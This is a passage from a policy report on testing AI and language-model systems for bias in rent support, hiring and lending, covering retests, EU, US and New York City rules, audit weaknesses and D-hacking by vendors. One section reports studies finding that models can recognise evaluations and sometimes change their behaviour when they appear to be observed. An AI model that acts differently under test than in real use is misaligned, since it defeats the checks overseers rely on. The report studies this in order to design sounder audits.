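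Vendors of hosted models regularly replace old versions, and no published experiment seems to have followed one model's bias through such updates. Comparisons between versions give mixed results. In the class-bias test by Kumar and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had similar bias rates, between 5% and 7%. In hiring, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names, while the much later GPT-5.4 mini had no significant gap. An update could therefore remove a bias, add one or make no difference, and the agency couldn't tell which from the old test result. The agency can ask for a contract that fixes the version and requires notice before a change.

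Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often do this, though estimates depend heavily on how researchers measure it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the activations of six open models differ between test prompts and real ones.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the findings on this conflict. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined how models' own values affect their answers, a different bias from prejudice against a group. Adding a line that told the model the prompt was part of an evaluation sharply reduced this bias in almost every model. Without that line, most models gave little or no sign of suspecting a test. Earlier work cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found that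 only five of 25 models complied with requests at noticeably different rates when they appeared to be under observation.

This premise is probably safer for the rent agency than the first two. An altered copy of a real request looks like any other, and a model that sees one file at a time cannot tell that the copy belongs to a pair. The agency should keep words like "test" and "fairness audit" out of the prompt, and mix some test files with real ones during a trial to see whether the results differ.

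**The stated use.** A caseworker who finds the summaries useful may start asking the model whether a tenant's story is believable, or have it draft refusal letters. The test result would not cover these uses, though it is unclear how often they occur in public agencies. *HALF* (2025), which compares models across several fields, found that a model with low bias in one field often has severe bias in another. The agency can reduce the risk by giving staff a button that produces the summary instead of an open chat window.

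None of the four premises is safe enough to rely on indefinitely. A pass justifies starting the stated use on a small scale, ideally in shadow mode first, and these retests should follow:

| When | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model | The full check, before the new version handles real requests |
| The agency changes the prompt, form or cut-off | The full set of pairs |
| The applicants change, for instance after a new eligibility rule | New pairs built from recent requests |
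| Staff want to use the model for something else | A separate check for that use |
| Every month | A fixed set of files, to detect unannounced changes |
| Every three months | Error rates by group, including a random sample from the ordinary queue |

Without the sample from the ordinary queue, the agency would learn about a missed eviction only if the tenant complained.

### The claim that no general-purpose model can be fair

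Anthis and colleagues argue that a general-purpose language model cannot be fair in any rigorous sense. One reason is that its training text is full of information about sex, origin and class, which nobody can remove without distorting the text. Another is that the right way to treat this information depends on the use. A lender should ignore whether an applicant is a woman, but a doctor may need to know that a patient is pregnant, so a correction that suits the lender could harm the patient. They also cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues (2021) that no useful model can be fair to every population it might meet.

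If Anthis and colleagues are right, a vendor's certificate that its model is "fair" means very little, and the agency shouldn't accept one in place of its own check. But their argument does not rule out a narrower finding, for example that this system, with this prompt, moved no more than 2% of requests on balance because of dialect. They recommend tests tied to a particular context. They also acknowledge that their argument is not a mathematical proof and does not settle how far a real system can partly satisfy a fairness measure.

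That objection still applies on a smaller scale inside the agency, because students, pensioners and refugees all ask for rent support, and no check will cover every group and combination of groups. The agency should report which comparisons it made and how large a gap each could have missed, and it should not call the system fair.

### The cost for a small agency

Computing costs less than people's time. Agarwal and colleagues ran their whole mortgage experiment on a single graphics processor, though with small models. If each run of the agency's system cost two cents, 49,610 runs would cost about $990. Reading 1,000 summaries at three minutes each takes 50 hours, and someone also has to build the pairs, run the trial with caseworkers and repeat much of the work after each update.

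Small agencies may be short of files as well as money. A town with 400 requests a year would need more than five years to collect 2,255 originals, and by then the oldest would be out of date. Making several pairs from each request doesn't solve this, because pairs from the same request tend to give similar results. Six such towns could pool a year's requests and share one check if they used the same system and had permission to share the data. Each town would still have to test its own caseworkers.

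A town that cannot do even this could use the model only for summarising requests and have a simple rule sort them by eviction date. It would still need to test the summaries, but not the ranking. If it can't test the summaries either, it should leave the model out and have caseworkers read the 400 requests, about eight a week.

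## How checks can be required

In December 2026, few laws would require the rent agency to run such a check. The strictest rules, in the EU, do not apply yet, and Colorado repealed the nearest American equivalent before it took effect. US federal agencies must test their own high-stakes systems. Elsewhere, the pressure to test comes mostly from lawsuits and contracts.

| Route | What it demands before launch | Who must comply | Penalty | In force in December 2026? |
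|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test: EU AI Act | Risk management, a search for bias, a conformity assessment and sometimes a rights assessment | Mainly developers | Usually up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No, from 2 December 2027 |
| Duty of care: Colorado's 2024 act | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Up to $20,000 per violation | No, repealed |
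| Notice and appeal: Colorado's 2026 law | Documentation and notices, but no bias test | Developers and deployers | The same, often after a chance to fix the problem | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| Government's own use: M-25-21 | Testing, an impact assessment and an internal review | US federal agencies | The agency has to stop using the system | Yes |
| Liability: discrimination and credit-reporting law | Usually no test, but a missing one can count against a defendant | Employers, lenders and some vendors | Damages and court orders | Yes |
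| Contract: Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Policies for governing AI | Mortgage lenders that sell them loans | Loss of the right to sell loans | Yes |
| Contract: M-26-04 | Neutrality terms and documentation | Vendors of language models to federal agencies | Loss of the contract | Yes |

### The EU's duty to test

The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is used to screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or evaluate who is eligible for essential public benefits. Four articles contain the main duties. The Act's term for the developer is "provider".

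- **Risk management (Article 9):** the provider has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must test the system before launch against measures and thresholds set in advance, as the rent agency did with its pass mark, but the Act leaves the numbers to the provider.
- **Data (Article 10):** the provider has to examine its training and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them.
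- **Conformity assessment (Article 43):** the provider has to confirm that the system meets the requirements. For hiring, credit and benefits it does this itself, with no outside examiner, then signs a declaration.
- **Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27):** before first use, certain deployers have to describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them and what staff will do if it does. This applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that assess credit or price life and health insurance. A private employer does not have to do one for a résumé screener.

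A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. A bank that buys a finished credit-scoring product is only a deployer. But if it instead writes a prompt to make a general-purpose model score borrowers, it has given the model a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties.

All this was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because of difficulties with the technical standards that providers are supposed to follow, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay could last much longer than 16 months for some products, because a system already on the market before the new date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later. For example, a vendor that launches a résumé screener in November 2027 could keep selling it unmodified without meeting the high-risk rules. Systems intended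 for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified. The exemption may matter less for language models, which vendors replace often, but it is unclear whether every new version counts as a substantial modification.

The amendment also makes it easier to look for bias. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, testers have to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive, along with religion, health and a few other traits. The Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains, but only where the use is "strictly necessary". Testers have to consider synthetic or non-sensitive data first. If those are inadequate, they have to disguise identities, restrict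 access to the sensitive data and delete it promptly. Orrick points out that the amendment does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

A tester can usually build counterfactual pairs without sensitive data, because the names are invented, but would need such data to compare error rates by ethnicity on real requests. Income, occupation and postcode are not on the list of sensitive data, so the strict-necessity rule should rarely hinder a test for class bias, though ordinary data protection law still applies.

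### Colorado's duty of care and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by AI. Deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme and assess their systems every year. Lawmakers postponed the start from February to June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the suit, the first time it had intervened in a case about a state AI law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). The court froze enforcement. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB26-189, which drops the duty of care.

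Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) recounts that businesses objected to the cost, and that even the governor who signed the 2024 act said it created a "complex compliance regime". xAI argued that requiring systems to avoid "differential treatment or impact" compels speech and builds the state's ideology into private products. No court has ruled on that argument, but it seems weaker for a résumé score than for a chatbot's essay, since American discrimination law has covered employers' tests for more than fifty years. The objection about cost is stronger, because "reasonable care" does not specify how much testing is enough. The act would have reduced this uncertainty by presuming that companies that followed its procedures had used reasonable care.

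The best argument for the old act is that it made companies look for bias that applicants cannot see. The new law relies more on applicants. Developers have to give deployers documentation about intended uses, known risks and categories of training data. Deployers have to tell people that they use an automated tool. If the outcome is adverse, they also have to explain the decision and the tool's part in it within 30 days. People can then correct false data and ask for a review by someone who has the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply defer to the tool.

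These rights would help someone whose file contains the wrong salary more than a borrower whose letter scored poorly because of her dialect. She sees only her own result, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law does not require anyone to correct a score. Deployers must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and many people will never ask for it, just as few people objected in the Dutch benefits case. Reviewers may also defer to the tool despite the rule, since biased recommendations strongly influenced participants in the hiring experiment.

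Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. xAI's suit is still pending, and xAI can ask the court to block the new law once the state adopts final rules.

### The US government's rules for itself

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in 2025, covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as access to a government programme. A federal agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact and have someone who did not develop the system review the assessment. It must also train staff, monitor for harm and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements for existing systems or stop using them.

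The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration and kept many of its requirements. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two. The earlier memorandum explicitly required agencies to find and reduce discrimination, notify the people affected and let them opt out. The new one calls for agencies to document possible effects on civil rights, but leaves out the specific duties on discrimination. An agency could therefore test a benefits model for overall accuracy and write briefly about civil rights without ever comparing error rates between groups. Small pilots are exempt from the full requirements, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede the agency's work.

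FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the April deadline and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the required entries for 90 high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The State Department listed no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither replied nor published an updated list.

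Other agencies avoided the requirements by reclassifying systems. The Energy Department changed two uses of Copilot, Microsoft's language-model assistant, from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records-management system. These changes may have been correct, since an office assistant isn't necessarily a basis for decisions about people. But the agency that would have to do the testing also decides whether it is required, and no outside regulator can fine the agency for a wrong decision. The problem is older than the current memorandum. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI policies.

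State and local governments run most of the American offices where people apply for welfare, food assistance or rent support. M-25-21 does not bind these governments, so it would not cover the rent agency.

### Suing the vendor

Liability, by contrast, seldom prescribes a test. Companies test because they might otherwise lose a lawsuit, so they have a reason to do so only if applicants can sue with some chance of winning. Two American cases could make it easier for applicants to sue successfully, since both are against the vendor whose software screened applicants for many employers.

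In *Mobley v. Workday*, jobseekers allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, among other traits. In 2024 the court let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use its tools. In 2025 it allowed a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) explains that this step requires little proof. In March 2026 the judge rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants claim disparate impact.

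In June, the judge went further and held that Workday could be directly liable under California's civil rights law, whether or not its customers are, because it allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, note that this could cover applicants who live and seek work in other states. The judge also let one woman argue that the software uses signs of medical leave as a proxy for disability. The suit names only Workday, though employers could face similar claims. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

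*Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in January 2026, relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people see and dispute their credit records, and does not depend on bias. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold collects information about applicants, including from social media, and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 rating each person's likelihood of success. They argue that this makes the scores consumer reports under the Act. Eightfold replies that it is a software company and does not compile files on applicants from outside sources, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The judge heard arguments on 4 August and had not ruled by the end of that month.

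According to the National Law Review, a willful violation of the credit-reporting law costs $100 to $1,000, so a suit on behalf of 100,000 applicants could cost a vendor $10 million to $100 million. But a win for the plaintiffs would mainly give applicants notice, access to their files and a chance to correct errors. A vendor could provide all three and still use a model that gives applicants lower scores for using a particular dialect.

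### State civil rights law, and whether testing helps a defendant

State laws have become more important as federal agencies abandon disparate impact. California's employment rules have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell applicants when they use it. Illinois also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. New Jersey's civil rights rules, adopted in December 2025, confirm that disparate impact is unlawful in lending and housing as well as in hiring. By contrast, Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, applies only to intentional discrimination.

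California gives employers the clearest legal reason to test. When an applicant alleges discrimination, the authorities may consider any anti-bias testing or the lack of it, including how recent and thorough it was and what the employer did about the results. Connecticut's new AI law also lets courts consider such evidence, and bars employers from defending themselves by blaming the software. Neither state treats a passed test as a complete defence.

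Companies worry that a bad test result will be used as evidence against them. In May 2026, the court in the Workday case held that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that it also mattered that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday did not lose this protection by mentioning in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias. The article advises companies to have lawyers direct their testing to reduce the risk that the results will be used against them.

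A company that follows this advice can find a bias privately and fix it, which may encourage more testing. It can also find a bias, do nothing and still advertise that it tests. But a defendant that wants credit in court for a good result generally has to disclose it, and usually cannot then keep closely related results secret. Secrecy also does not cover everything a company knows. The same court ordered Workday to produce demographic records of its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools and the records could show whether it knew of disparities.

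Testing therefore helps most when the employer acts on what it finds. An employer that finds a gap between two groups, changes the prompt and records the improvement has good evidence of care. If it finds the gap and launches anyway, it has probably made its legal position worse than if it had not tested, unless a court lets it keep the result secret. Not testing is still a poor strategy. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns that a court or agency may infer adverse impact if an employer keeps no data on it.

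### Contracts and purchasing

A large buyer can require a check without new legislation. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders, and losing the right to sell to them would seriously hurt many lenders. In 2026 both began to require lenders that use AI to have policies for governing it and managing its risks. Each lender still decides how to test for bias and how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The requirements do not cover car loans, credit cards or mortgages that the lender keeps.

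Memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, directs federal agencies to put two principles into contracts for language models: truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Vendors have to supply documentation about the model and a way for users to report problems. The memorandum mostly addresses political bias, and a model that gives balanced answers about abortion could still recommend lower salaries to women.

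The neutrality terms could even discourage vendors from correcting bias. The executive order behind the memorandum names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not promote, so a vendor might worry that reducing a racial gap will look like a breach of the terms. The vendor could reduce this risk by documenting that the correction made the model treat identical applications alike, which is hard to describe as favouring anyone.

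The rent agency could write much better terms for its purpose by requiring the vendor to permit testing and share its own test results, as well as keeping the model version fixed. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate access to their scoring data and the vendor's test results. A small town has little power to insist on these terms alone, but towns that pool their requests for testing could also buy together.

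### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could override any of these state rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. The Justice Department set up a task force for this in January 2026, but by the end of August the task force had not sued any state, according to Epstein Becker Green. Like the order on disparate impact, Executive Order 14365 cannot cancel a law by itself.

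Two draft bills would go further. A House draft from June would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but let them keep regulating how AI is used, including in employment. Epstein Becker Green expects most existing state employment laws to survive it. Duties on developers, such as the documentation that Colorado requires, seem more vulnerable than duties on employers. A Senate draft reported in September combines a duty of care for AI companies with a broader override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that Congress was unlikely to act on either draft before the November elections. No override appears to have become law by early December.

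General civil rights laws would be harder to displace than laws written for AI. A ban on hiring discrimination applies whether a model or a recruiter rejects the applicant, so a state that lost its AI statute could still bring a discrimination case.

### Summaries can escape the rules

Most of these rules depend on how much the AI influences a decision, which leaves a gap for one of the most common uses of language models, summarising information. Colorado's law excludes tools used only to summarise or organise information for a person to review. M-25-21 covers AI that is a principal basis for a decision, and an agency could argue that a summary is not. Under the EU AI Act, a provider may decide that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment.

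The EU's exemption is the hardest to exploit. It does not apply if the system profiles people, as a résumé scorer does. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system before launch, and regulators can ask to see the document. Lewis Silkin reports that the European Commission tried to drop the registration requirement but failed.

A rule that exempts summaries would miss a bias like the one in the care notes, where one model understated women's needs, even though a busy manager may read only the summary. A better rule would depend on whether staff normally read the original file before deciding. If they don't, the summary is in practice part of the decision and should get the same test as a score.

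### Which route would catch class bias

The EU AI Act could reach class bias most directly. Articles 9 and 10 refer to fundamental rights, and the EU Charter forbids discrimination based on social origin and property. A provider that tested its system for racial bias but ignored class would then have a gap in its risk assessment. The provider could argue that the equality directives that bind employers do not cover class, and which reading will prevail won't be clear until regulators start enforcing the duties. A welfare office's impact assessment has a better chance of covering class, because it must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, and nearly everyone affected by a welfare office's system is poor.

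Colorado's new law and the credit-reporting law help poor applicants in another way, since neither depends on a protected characteristic. Someone rejected partly because of a warehouse job could ask for a human review in Colorado. But he would have to suspect that the job had counted against him, and he would have nothing to correct because his employment history would be accurate.

American discrimination suits can challenge the use of signs of class only when those signs are linked to a protected trait. Illinois's rule on zip codes helps, but the applicant must still link the area to a protected group. The Workday claim about medical leave would not help someone whose career gap followed a factory closure. California, Illinois and New Jersey protect a person's source of income in housing, which may help a tenant with a rent voucher but not a jobseeker who once claimed benefits.

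Contracts are the most practical route for now, because the buyer can require checks for any signal it chooses. The rent agency could require vendors to pass its comparisons for postcode, spelling and benefit history without first proving that the law forbids those biases. But a buyer with no interest in class bias will not require these checks.

### Developers, deployers or both

Neither the developer nor the deployer of a model can do the whole check alone, because the developer does not know the deployer's prompt and the deployer usually cannot inspect or retrain the model. Putting the duty on developers still seems efficient, because one developer can serve thousands of deployers.

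The Workday case has shown that evidence can be hard to get from either a vendor or the employers that use its software. Workday's contracts say that its customers own their applicants' data, so the court refused to make Workday produce it. When the plaintiffs subpoenaed other companies, some told them to ask Workday instead. A vendor needs the applicants' data to calculate an impact ratio, and if the ratio is bad, an employer may be unable to find out why without access to the model.

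Both therefore need duties, divided according to what each controls:

| Who | What the law should require |
|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Test for known stereotypes, including class; disclose the results; give notice before changing the model |
| Vendor of the finished product | Test it on typical files for its stated use; let customers run their own tests |
| Deployer | Test the whole system with its own prompt, files and staff; keep results by group |

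This would cost more than making one party responsible, and some tests would overlap, though small deployers could share the work. The law also has to stop the stronger party from using a contract to pass its liability to the weaker one. Colorado's new law does this for discrimination claims under state law by dividing liability according to fault and voiding contract terms that would shift it.

The EU AI Act requires too little of private employers that use AI in hiring. They have to follow the provider's instructions and arrange human oversight, but they do not have to assess the effect on applicants' rights, however many people they reject. Banks that use AI to decide on loans do have to make that assessment, although hiring is probably the use most exposed to bias.

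## How checks can be audited

Even where the law requires a check, an employer can run a poor test or publish only the best of several. A bias audit is an examination of a system's results by group, done or verified by someone other than its developer or user. Its value depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Who does the audit, and who chooses and pays them?
2. What access does the auditor get to the system, its settings and the records of real decisions?
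3. Against what standard does the auditor judge the results?
4. Who sees the results?

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Researchers and state auditors have since examined how well it works.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) took effect in July 2023. The law and the city's rules bar employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool, and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

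The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The law does not specify what access the auditor gets. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, usually calculated from records of past selections.

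Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet. The city's rules include a sample audit of an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which white applicants have a ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33. An employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

For tools that produce scores, the audit compares how many people in each group score above the median, not above the employer's real cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audited ratio would be 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, 16 men and 4 women, the real ratio for interviews is 0.25.

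An employer that has never used a tool can rely on an audit that used other employers' records or test data. This is reasonable for software that works the same way everywhere but risky for a language model, because adding a real company's details to the prompt created racial gaps in experiments by Karvonen and Marks. Another employer's audit would not detect a gap caused by the new employer's own prompt.

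### How employers can decide they are not covered

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a model's score and a recruiter's rating 50% of the weight each could therefore argue that it needs no audit, while a competitor that gives the same model's score 60% would need one.

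The output also has to be a prediction or classification, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. A prose summary probably falls outside this definition, even if it is all the recruiter reads.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Some of the others may have broken the law, but some may not have used a tool the law covers, and others may have emailed their notices. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

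Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. *Null Compliance* puts the highest possible fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help rejected applicants bring one.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed every audit they could find up to early November 2024. New York City keeps no central collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. The researchers found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Two of them work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on the subject, but the team published its data and code.

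Of these audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This and the earlier study's finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8 can both be true, because each audit contains many ratios. If each audit had 20 ratios, and each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 56% of audits would have at least one below 0.8.

Missing data makes even these ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and a few had more unknown applicants than known ones. The law requires the audit to state how many people it left out, but not how they could change the result. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible range for each group's selection rate. If x applicants are unknown, the range is:

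selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Both limits assume that every applicant whose group is unknown belongs to the group being checked. The lower limit assumes that all of them were rejected, and the upper limit that all were selected. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.90. If 50 more applicants did not state their race, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 45/150 (30%) to 95/150 (63%), and the ratio from 0.60 to 1.27.

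By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, and the share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If it selected 25 of the 50 unknown applicants in the example, it could have rejected at most 25 uncounted Black applicants, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.72.

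Of the 44 audit reports, 16% used test data, and in at least one case a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. Such an audit cannot show how the tool treats people. Some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so readers could compare the two only if someone had saved the first. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

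### What the city missed

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces New York City's AI hiring law, examined the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. Auditors for the New York State Comptroller, who scrutinises public bodies, reviewed the same audits and identified at least 17 potential problems. In their December 2025 report, the state auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

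Some of the 17 potential violations might turn out to be lawful. But the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints, yet staff at the city's hotline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. Even with a working hotline, few applicants would know that a tool had rejected them or that such tools needed an audit.

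The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, it promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has also gained more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, used to lead consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In an autumn speech, he emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

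New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. These changes do not alter what an audit has to measure. As of early December 2026, no penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have become public.

### When merged results hide a gap

Local Law 144 lets an auditor merge results from different jobs and employers, which can hide a gap even when every figure is correct. Suppose two jobs use the same screening tool:

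| | Black applicants passed | White applicants passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 180 of 300 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67, white applicants behind |
| Second job | 20 of 100 (20%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.40, Black applicants behind |
| Both jobs merged | 200 of 400 (50%) | 190 of 400 (47.5%) | 0.95, white applicants behind |

The merged ratio of 0.95 hides the fact that the ratio for each job is well below 0.8. The merged ratio is high because most Black applicants applied for the job where their group had the higher pass rate, which offset their poor results in the other. Their success in the first job does not help Black applicants for the second.

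Bommasani and colleagues found this kind of masking in a set of about 4.2 million real applications for 1,746 positions. Pymetrics screened all the applicants by scoring how they played online games, rather than by using a language model. The games were meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Pymetrics trained its models to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in a role played from how random people in its database played.

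Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio was below 0.8, consistent with pymetrics's own published analysis. But when the researchers examined each position separately, they found that 10.62% of positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% of positions and about 15% of applications.

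The gaps are strong evidence against relying on a merged ratio, which masked them. The same masking could easily occur with a language model whose prompt and cut-off differ from job to job. The gaps do not prove unlawful discrimination, because employers might have been able to justify them. About 60% of applicants had also not reported their race.

Many jobs attract too few applicants to give a reliable ratio when analysed separately. Merging similar occupations is not a good solution, because it also hid nearly all the gaps in the pymetrics data. It would be better to merge only jobs that share a prompt, a list of requirements and a cut-off, and to describe the remaining small jobs as untested.

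### Choosing the test that passes

A vendor can also mislead without falsifying anything, by running several tests and publishing only the best result. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) call this D-hacking, short for discrimination-hacking. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that looks significant. Gerchick and colleagues describe D-hacking as choosing the data or models that give the most favourable figures.

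Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women, a ratio of 0.75. In a test with 200 people of each sex, the measured ratio would be 0.8 or higher by chance about a third of the time. A vendor that ran five such tests on different applicants would have about an 85% chance of getting at least one such result. With a language model, the vendor might not need new applicants, because the model's answers can vary between runs on the same files.

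Three safeguards would make this harder:

- **Tests fixed in advance.** Before anyone sees results, the auditor files a plan with the regulator that states the model version, the prompt, the cut-off, the period and the comparisons. A plan to use every application from January to December prevents the vendor from choosing its best three months.
- **Hidden test files.** If the vendor has the files, it can adjust the prompt until those particular files pass. The auditor should therefore write them privately and replace them regularly, since a vendor that hosts the system can save whatever passes through it.
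- **Full logs.** The vendor records every test run, including abandoned ones, with the date and the exact settings. A reader can then see whether the published result was the first attempt or the twentieth.

Logs are the weakest of the three when the vendor keeps them, because the vendor can test a private copy without recording it. Fixing the plan in advance probably helps most, because it also limits what the vendor can gain from testing in secret. An employer could still hire several auditors and publish only the most favorable report, so the regulator should register each audit when the employer orders it.

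### What the auditor can see

An outsider who can only send files to a system and read its replies can still build counterfactual pairs and find out whether a different postcode changes the score. This needs no cooperation from the developer when the model is open to the public, which is how researchers ran many of the experiments on lending and hiring. But an outsider rarely knows an employer's prompt or cut-off, and has no record of what happened to real applicants. Each further kind of access answers more questions:

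| Access | What the auditor can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only | Whether a sign of group or class changes the reply | How real applicants fared |
| Prompt, settings and cut-off as well | Whether the tested system is the one in use, and which instruction causes a gap | How real applicants fared |
| Records of real decisions as well | Impact ratios for each job, and how often staff overrule the model | Results for people whose group is unknown |
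| The model itself as well | Whether the model retains information about race that a new prompt could bring into play | Whether staff will use the system differently later |

Prompts and records are more useful to an auditor than the model's internals, because a model's associations predict its decisions poorly. Access to the internals matters more to a developer trying to correct a bias, or to an auditor who has found a gap and cannot explain it. An employer that rents a closed model cannot grant this access. Gerchick and colleagues recommend considering a compromise from Casper and colleagues (2024), in which the developer lets auditors run any test remotely without seeing the weights.

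In practice, auditors often lack even the records they need. Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews by Groves and colleagues in which auditors working under Local Law 144 described serious difficulty getting data.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on vendors for work has a reason not to upset them. One auditor in the New York collection judged tools against several standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on any of them. The auditor may have been lenient, but employers may also have chosen not to publish the bad reports.

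Two studies of pymetrics show how independence might affect an audit's findings. The company paid outside researchers for the earlier one, which inspected seven of its models and found that their training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues worked under an agreement that did not let pymetrics edit, restrict or veto their research, and they found adverse impact in real use. The first team examined how a few models were built and the second examined the results for millions of applications, so payment does not necessarily explain the difference, although a company that commissions a study can choose the narrower question.

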